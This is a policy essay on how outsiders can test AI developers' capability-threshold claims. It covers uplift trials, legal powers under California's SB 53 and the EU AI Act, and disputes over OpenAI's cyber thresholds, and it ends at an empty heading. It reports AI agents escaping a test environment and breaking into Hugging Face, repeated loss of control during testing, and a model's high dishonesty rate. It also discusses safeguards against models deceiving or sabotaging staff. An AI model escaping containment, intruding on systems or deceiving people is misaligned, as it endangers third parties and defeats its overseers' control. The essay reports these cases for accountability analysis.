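Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities is a precaution, which commits Anthropic to safeguards without making a firm claim about the model. Ruling out CB-2 is a firm claim that the model lacks an ability, so it needs evidence. Once a company has conceded the lower of two thresholds, an outsider should concentrate on how it ruled out the higher one.

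A developer can rely largely on comparison with an earlier model to judge whether a new one crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model, and the Opus 5 card makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Not repeating the whole assessment for a weaker model is reasonable, but a mistake about the stronger one would carry over to every model Anthropic compares with it.

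The rule-out also depends on the wording of CB-2, which Anthropic changed on 26 May 2026, two days before the date on the Opus 4.8 card. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the new wording requires that a model "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind world-leading specialists have. He thinks this threshold is strictly harder to cross and that the change therefore weakens the policy. He also objects that the system card describes the change as a clarification, while the policy describes it as a revision.

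Mowshowitz is right about the direction of the change. A model that saved an expert team a year of work without replacing a top virologist would seem to meet the old description but not the new one. Anthropic says it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". If a shortage of top specialists is what prevents such attacks, help with other steps matters less. The new threshold may also be easier to test, since evaluators can give the model and the specialists the same problems. But it is also easier to conclude that a model falls below the new threshold. Matching ordinary experts on a virology test, which would have left the question open under the old wording, could now support that finding. There is no public evidence that any model crossed the old threshold and was then judged to be below it because the wording changed.

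### A trial of "meaningful" help

Uplift trials are the most direct way to find out whether a model gives novices meaningful help, because they measure what people achieve with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

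For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. Their tasks simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

The trial also showed that researchers can set up a baseline group without AI access. They blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on participants' devices and on the network. Only four people in the internet group reported occasional AI use. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, which a trial like this could approximate, although its participants otherwise used the web as it was in 2025.

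The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

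The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, with the largest advantage in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

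Whether this counts as "meaningful" help depends on a definition that developers haven't given. If a threshold required AI to triple novices' success on a typical task, the trial would support concluding that the models of mid-2025 had not crossed it, because the whole interval lies below 3. If it required a doubling, the trial would be inconclusive, because the interval contains both 1, meaning no effect, and 2. If any improvement counted, the evidence would favour the conclusion that the models had crossed the threshold, but would not establish it. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

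The trial also illustrates why a high indicator score does not settle the question. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their performance on biology benchmarks, including the VCT, and leading models had outperformed experts on such tests. In the laboratory, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Novices may fail to notice a wrong answer that an expert would catch. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows a technique better than text can.

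But the trial does not rule out the risk that the frameworks address. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. They had 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Newer models may help more. In other ways the work was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

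### How many people a trial would need

The trial was inconclusive largely because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

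n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm in either direction to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a doubling from 5% to 10%, the first term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 430.

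| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | About 70 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 7.1% | About 2,000 |

The last row applies the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task to a 5% starting rate. Detecting even the doubling would take about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as in the largest trial so far. If each worked for 156 hours, they would spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory. AI companies also release models faster than researchers can run trials. Two new models came out during this eight-week trial, and its results appeared six months after it ended.

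Trials need many participants when success is rare, so researchers can make them smaller by choosing an easier task or counting intermediate steps. The result is then weaker evidence of whether a novice could finish the whole process, which is what a word like "enables" in OpenAI's tier refers to. Uplift can therefore be measured for parts of the process, but at present hardly for the whole.

A company that finds "no significant uplift" among 30 volunteers has learned little, because a trial of that size would probably miss a large effect. An outsider should compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the uplift that the threshold counts as meaningful. If the company publishes neither figure, others can't check a claim that the trial rules out meaningful uplift.

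### A number that only the company can estimate

Outsiders with enough money and volunteers could run a larger uplift trial, but they could not easily judge whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which depends on how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic has changed this threshold several times.

| Version | In force from | Threshold for AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
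| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Lower level: fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: causes "dramatic acceleration", about a 1,000-fold increase in effective computing power in one year |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier teams, in practice by compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
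| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that the doubling refers to overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |

The figure of 1,000 in version 2.2 comes from a short calculation. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A tenfold rise in effective compute means that a model improved as much as it would have with ten times the computing power. Anthropic estimated that three sources of growth multiplied together each year:

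- the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold;
- better training algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold;
- improvements after the main training, such as better tools and prompting, were worth a further 3-fold.

The product is about 35 a year, so two years of progress is 35², or roughly 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. It cited published research for the first two factors but called the third an informal estimate. The threshold depends heavily on that estimate. It would be about 550 if the third factor were 2, and about 2,200 if it were 4.

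To apply the current version, someone has to estimate how fast AI capabilities are improving, how fast they improved between 2018 and 2024, and how much of the difference is due to AI. Outsiders can attempt the first two from public benchmarks. The third requires comparing actual progress with what would have happened without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, but the extra computing power the company bought would alone have made it 1.5 times as fast, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold (2 divided by 1.5), which is below the threshold. Only the company knows how it used its computing power and staff, and even the company can only estimate what would have happened without AI.

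The clarification in version 3.1 makes a large difference. In a simple model where progress depends equally on research effort and computing power, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress only about 1.4-fold, and doubling the speed of progress takes a fourfold rise in productivity. If research effort counts for 70% of progress, productivity has to rise about 2.7-fold. A company survey showing that staff work twice as fast would therefore fall well short of establishing that the threshold has been crossed. How far short depends on research effort's share of progress, which nobody has measured well.

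Anthropic has so far found every model it assessed to be below the threshold. When it ruled out the lower level for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it conceded that doing so with confidence was getting harder. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Two weeks after Anthropic's concession, version 3.0 of its framework dropped the lower level and kept a single threshold close to the old higher one. But the new version's sabotage threshold calls for an argument similar to the one the lower level would have required, so the change did not remove the safeguard entirely.

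In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic finds that the model's AI research abilities are comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. But it also finds that the model is "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it does not cross the threshold for acceleration due to AI. The claim about substitution is Anthropic's judgment about its own employees' work. It may well be correct, but an outsider would need to know what that work consists of to test it.

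Anthropic's own estimate also helps determine when it must show outside reviewers a nearly unredacted report. Version 3.0 requires a full external review only if a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines by the same twofold acceleration. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews anyway, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April.

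Company judgments can also change for reasons that outsiders can partly see. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its risk assessment changed because uncertainty increased after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A holistic judgment can thus consider a model's conduct, which may become public even when the test scores do not.

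### Criteria that the public can't see

In 2025 Anthropic had a more specific threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than the one it published. It wrote in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", so it kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it with organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models.

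In its 2025 comparison of frameworks with the EU Code, the Future of Life Institute described this list as available only to selected organisations. The policy mentions only a plan to share the list, so it doesn't show which organisations received it. The Institute also found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's published thresholds to particular tests.

Readers of the policy had only a description of the threshold, which Anthropic had to interpret, while anyone with the list had something closer to a set of items to check. A university team could have shown that a model had one of the listed capabilities without knowing that the result mattered. A safety institute with the list could have recognised the result, but the policy gave it no role in the decision. Under this plan, the Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' own association, would have had access to criteria that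 independent researchers lacked.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep the contents of its list of capabilities secret. In its 2025 report on the Claude Opus 4 safeguards, it withheld details of the threat models it had prioritised to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse, and the same concern applies to the list. The concern does not apply to some other facts about the list, such as whether Anthropic had changed it since the last model or whether a new model had any of the capabilities on it.

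Under Version 2.2, Anthropic also expected to share evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing a summary when it did not release a model widely. An outsider might then have neither the criteria nor the scores.

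## What evidence an outsider can get, and what has to be proved

Someone outside a company who thinks that one of its models has crossed a threshold could be making any of three claims:

- A capability claim is that the model can do what the threshold describes, such as breaking into a small company's network.
- A rule claim is that the company's own rule for declaring a crossing applies, so the company should be treating the model as over the threshold.
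- A misstatement claim is that the company gave a false or misleading account of the model's ability, or of how its rule applied.

Evidence for a capability claim comes from tests, trials and real incidents. The tester needs access to the model and a test that resembles the dangerous ability, but doesn't need the company's files.

For a rule claim, the outsider needs the framework in force on the relevant date and evidence of the fact the rule depends on. If that fact is a score on a public test, the outsider can run the test. If the rule is that a safety board decides based on all the evidence, the outsider needs the company's records to learn what the board saw and whether it followed the framework's procedure.

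A misstatement claim requires the statement itself, evidence that it was wrong, and usually evidence of what the company knew when it made it.

An outsider can prove one of these claims without proving the others. For example, Grok Code Fast 1's dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK exceeded xAI's limit. That supports a claim that a rule was broken, but it doesn't show that the model could cause a catastrophe.

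A model crosses the invented Breakwater threshold by completing 12 of 40 hacking tasks. Suppose the company publishes a score of 9 and an outsider gets 15 from the released model. The outsider's result supports the capability claim to the extent that the test is a good measure. It also strongly supports the rule claim, although the company may dispute the grading. It does little to prove the misstatement claim, because the company may honestly have got 9. If the company's logs contain an earlier run of 14 that it left out, the published score was misleading, but the outsider can't see the logs. The company could also misstate something even if the model hadn't crossed the threshold, for example by writing that it gave the model ten attempts at each task when it gave it one.

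### What SB 53 penalises

SB 53 does not penalise a developer for having a dangerous model, so a capability claim alone doesn't establish a violation. California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) contains the penalty provision, which covers large frontier developers that do any of the following:

- fail to publish or send a document that the law requires;
- make a statement that the law forbids;
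- fail to report a critical safety incident;
- fail to comply with their own framework.

Crossing a threshold violates a developer's framework only if the developer then fails to do what the framework requires, such as adding safeguards before release. Anyone who claims a violation therefore has to show both that the requirement applied and that the developer didn't meet it.

Section 22757.12(e) of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) prohibits any statement by a developer that is "materially false or misleading" and concerns the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is implementing and complying with its framework. "Materially" means that the error has to matter, so a wrong score close to a threshold would probably count, but a wrong date in a model card probably wouldn't.

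The ban has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The legislature added this exception late in the bill's passage. A legislative analysis lists it beside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a researcher with a convincing result has to persuade that office to act. The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which a company counts as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue. The total could still be large if a court counted many violations, but the penalty section has no rule for counting them. A developer that ran a model for 100 days without a required safeguard might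 have committed one violation or 100.

### How vague wording supports a good-faith defence

The other invented threshold depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful help", and the university trial found a gain of 15 percentage points. If the company had published a statement that its model gives no such help, and the Attorney General sued over it, the vague wording would help the company in two ways.

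Descriptive wording would help the company defend its statement. The company could accept the university's figures but maintain that 15 percentage points isn't meaningful, and a court would have no published standard for rejecting that. Even if the court decided that 15 points was meaningful, the company could invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, arguing that informed people might reasonably disagree and that it honestly held the other view. If the company had instead written "raises a novice's success rate by less than 10 percentage points" when its own trial showed 15, it would have to explain an error of fact.

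The defence requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest, so a company that sincerely believed its model was safe after a day of careless testing might not qualify. It also covers only statements, not failures to comply with the framework, though vague wording would again leave room to argue about what compliance required.

Private documents are the greater danger to such a defence. Some developers, such as OpenAI, have cut-off scores that they don't publish. If the Attorney General obtained those scores and found that a model had exceeded them, the developer would have to justify its public statement against its own standard. Once an investigator has the scores, a mixed threshold with unpublished cut-offs therefore protects a company less than a threshold with no cut-offs. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to write down fewer cut-offs, although a company whose framework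 promises to set levels in advance would break that promise by not having them.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. The argument about speed is good, and xAI's discarded benchmarks illustrate it. But the law holds a developer less firmly to a vague commitment than to a definite one, and SB 53 lets developers decide how definite their commitments are.

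How detailed a framework must be is still partly open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says this is one of the early implementation choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. The state could make it harder for developers to rely on vague wording by deciding that a framework with no test, value or decision rule doesn't adequately describe how the developer assesses its thresholds. The statute's wording gives some support to that reading but doesn't require it.

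### What the state receives and the public doesn't

A developer must keep the unredacted framework for five years, so the Attorney General could use it to check a rule claim long after the event. A member of the public would have only the developer's description of what it redacted.

Models that a company uses only in-house are even harder to assess from outside. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are incident reports and reports from protected employees. The lack of public access matters most for thresholds on AI research and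 loss of control, because a model may well cross them inside the company months before anyone outside can query it.

According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated report on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and the Attorney General must begin annual reports at the same time. These figures could show that incidents are becoming more common, but they can't support a claim about a particular company's model.

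### Who can see what

The table shows what each kind of outsider, and an employee willing to speak, can usually see. API access means being able to query a model through the interface a developer sells to programmers.

| Who | What they can usually see | Capability claim | Rule claim | Misstatement claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member of the public with API access | The released model with its safeguards on, the published framework and model cards | Yes, if the model does the dangerous thing; a failure shows little | Only for a numeric threshold on a public test | Only if public documents or test results contradict the company |
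| Independent researcher | The same, plus the results of the researcher's own trials, and full control of any model with downloadable weights | Yes, if the money and volunteers are available | As above, with stronger evidence | Rarely more than a member of the public |
| Invited evaluator | Often the model before release, sometimes with safeguards off, for a limited time | Yes, with better elicitation than other outsiders | Yes for a numeric threshold; for a descriptive one, only evidence for the company to weigh | Yes, if the company misreports the evaluator's findings |
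| Employee | Internal results, discussions and unreleased models, depending on the job | Yes | Often, including whether the company followed its procedure | Yes, with documents that show what the company knew |
| Auditor | Whatever records the contract or the law opens | Usually only by reviewing the company's tests | Yes for procedure; for a word like "meaningful", only with an agreed standard | Yes, by comparing records with published statements |
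| Regulator | Documents it can compel and, in the EU, the model itself | Yes in the EU, by testing; in California, through expert witnesses | Yes | Yes, and it can act on the finding |

Invited evaluators have better access than any other outsiders except public authorities, but the developer chooses the evaluator, the model version, the time allowed and often the terms of publication. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is more persuasive if the evaluator could test the model with refusals removed. If the evaluator finds that the model lacks the ability, that result is persuasive only if the evaluator also discloses how long the tests took and what the developer withheld.

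Employees can support the widest range of claims because they can see what the company knew. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe, but not proof, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act.

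The protection is narrow in other ways. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who came across a damning test result wouldn't be covered. The legislature removed contractors from the protection late in the process, although companies often use them to test models. The list of protected disclosures doesn't include telling a journalist or an academic. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

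A vague threshold also makes employees less sure that they are protected if they speak up. If an engineer thinks a model's help to novices has become "meaningful" but the company's safety board disagrees, the engineer may doubt that this amounts to reasonable cause and stay quiet.

### Auditors

SB 53 doesn't require audits, but Illinois will from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53. It requires published frameworks and incident reports, and adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

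*California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (WilmerHale, on Mondaq, 2026) lists AI auditing among the subjects of the bills that California legislators sent to Governor Newsom at the end of August. One bill that he signed, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Child safety is a different risk from the ones in frontier frameworks, but California has now accepted compulsory independent audits for one kind of AI product. On 18 November the state went further and recommended safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. These are proposals for legislation and are not yet binding.

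Even under a descriptive threshold, an auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the decision-makers saw the unfavourable results, whether they decided before release, and whether the published account matches the records. But there is no standard for "meaningful" uplift like the accounting standards that financial auditors use. An auditor can therefore confirm that a board met and considered the evidence, and still be unable to judge whether it reached the right answer.

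Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. The verification part is less developed. SB 53 gives the Attorney General a right to sue but no power to test a model, and gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries that the developers write themselves. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, both of which have a stake in these questions.

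### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can demand more than a Californian prosecutor can. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, using these provisions:

- Under Article 91, it can require a provider to supply documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to assess compliance or when it is investigating systemic risk. It can require access through an API or by other technical means, including source code.
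- Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion would therefore face a maximum fine of €300 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful company that made an honest mistake has some protection. The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

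The power to request information under Article 91 could matter more for vague thresholds than the power to test. The AI Office, acting for the Commission, can ask a provider which result would have led it to declare that a model had entered a tier, and can then check any result the provider names. A provider that says no result would have been decisive would find it hard to maintain that its tiers are "measurable", as the Code of Practice requires.

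By 24 August the AI Office had sent formal requests to leading laboratories. These requests are an early step and do not imply a finding against any laboratory. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the answers may settle a question for the AI Office without the public learning anything new.

Outsiders have two ways to bring evidence to the Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. A researcher with a strong result could take it to the panel. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file a complaint against the model's provider. European whistleblower law protects contractors' staff who report breaches, which SB 53 does not.

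### What attorneys general have done

American states have mostly used older consumer-protection laws, and much of their activity has concerned OpenAI. At least eight states have sued the company over alleged harm to its chatbot's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other actions followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a 4 August letter on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead (2026), several attorneys general objected that OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards and had not confirmed that the environment was isolated. The coalition also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General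 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands documents under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

States begin with little more evidence than anyone else. In a consumer-law complaint against OpenAI in June, the Florida Attorney General claimed personal knowledge only of the company's public statements. The complaint made every other allegation "upon information and belief", which means that a party believes something but can't yet prove it.

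California had opened a formal investigation by September and served OpenAI with a subpoena late that month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

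Even a subpoena may produce little evidence. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the allegation in the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests that it still hopes to hear from insiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman told reporters that the company had briefed the office several times and, according to the Associated Press, said it had published detailed technical and independent reports. One of the state's main figures did come from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, admitted losing control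 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in the suit, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit doesn't use SB 53's penalty provision. Neither claim, as described there, requires the state to prove that a model crossed a capability threshold. The Unfair Competition Law may also be easier to use against misleading statements than SB 53, because California courts don't generally require the state to prove an intent to deceive and the law doesn't include SB 53's good-faith exception. It also allows the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a penalty.

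California is seeking a smaller penalty per violation, $2,500 from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which would make the total much larger. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

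The case may matter more for the evidence it produces. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". It could also bring out internal test results and discussions about them, evidence that a misstatement claim usually lacks. Myrow cautions that court cases give this visibility only if the parties don't settle before trial. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, but such investigations can take years. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident.

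## Two disputes over OpenAI's thresholds in 2026

Outsiders accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of crossing one of its own thresholds without doing what it had promised to do at that point. The February dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the July dispute was about the models that broke into Hugging Face. Both accusations relied on OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Their wording is close to that of cyber Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

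### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule this out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

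OpenAI based the decision on three tests: professional-level hacking challenges; CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications; and attacks on 15 simulated networks. OpenAI considers success on all three necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight.

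OpenAI's written account doesn't state the cut-offs, but readers can guess at one. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, and it measures consistency with CVE-Bench, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If CVE-Bench made the difference, the cut-off lay between those scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. Given that uncertainty, a precautionary classification is sensible.

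OpenAI's framework requires several safeguards for a model classified as High in cybersecurity. The dispute concerned the safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which are meant to protect against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work while OpenAI's staff are using it heavily. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have gone ahead without these safeguards.

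OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. It had already made this point in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning clearer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

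### What the framework's text supports

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the entry for High cyber ability, in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI wrote there that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass technical safeguards might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The requirement is in the next column, headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, and this risk arises only with long-range autonomy, then the safeguard is needed only for models with long-range autonomy.

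But the requirement itself has no such condition, and two other passages count against OpenAI. In the framework's entry on long-range autonomy, the listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in *any* tracked category. That response depends on the model's High classification rather than its autonomy. OpenAI could point out that the column is headed "potential response", though the entry uses the word "require".

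The other passage lists arguments that OpenAI may use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One of them is "lack of autonomous capability". This suggests that OpenAI wrote the framework expecting a safeguards report even for a model that can't act alone, with evidence that it can't. A lack of autonomy would then be a way of meeting the requirement, not an exemption from it. The Midas Project's reading is therefore the better one, although OpenAI's isn't absurd.

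The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI could have written a report concluding that the model lacked autonomy. It would have had to set out its evidence and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI told Nolan that the group confirmed the judgment about autonomy, but the public can't see the group's reasons.

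If the requirement did apply, OpenAI had almost conceded that it hadn't met it. OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its Codex models, but only after the fact, and it wrote in the system card that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate" for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### Testing for long-range autonomy

If OpenAI's reading of the text is right, the dispute is about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The table applies the six questions to both abilities.

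| Question | High cyber ability | Long-range autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What ability? | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks | Carries out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction |
| Which test? | Three named tests | None of its own; proxies such as TerminalBench |
| What value? | Cut-offs exist, but OpenAI doesn't state them in its account | None |
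| What baseline? | Existing bottlenecks, undefined | None |
| What conditions? | Several attempts per task, with hacking tools | Settings like those of the released product |
| Who decides, by what rule? | The Safety Advisory Group and company leaders; High if they can't rule it out | The same group and other internal experts; no stated rule |

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The more serious problem is that it used opposite defaults for cyber ability and autonomy. It assumed that the model was over the cyber threshold because it couldn't show otherwise. But it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy and proceeded as though the model lacked it. Under the cyber rule, OpenAI would have had to show that its proxy tests ruled out long-range autonomy, which would have been hard because it didn't consider those tests robust.

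The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model could automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. It's hard to see how a company could be unsure whether a model has the first ability but confident that it lacks the second. OpenAI might answer that the definition of autonomy involves longer sequences of actions, including deceiving people where necessary, and that simulated networks don't test this.

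Outside testers found evidence on both sides, which OpenAI included in the system card. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Irregular, a security firm, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped early to give up or seek a hint, and the testers had to make it continue. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence doesn't settle whether the model had the ability, because nobody had specified how much autonomy was enough.

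### Which document was binding, and what came of the complaint

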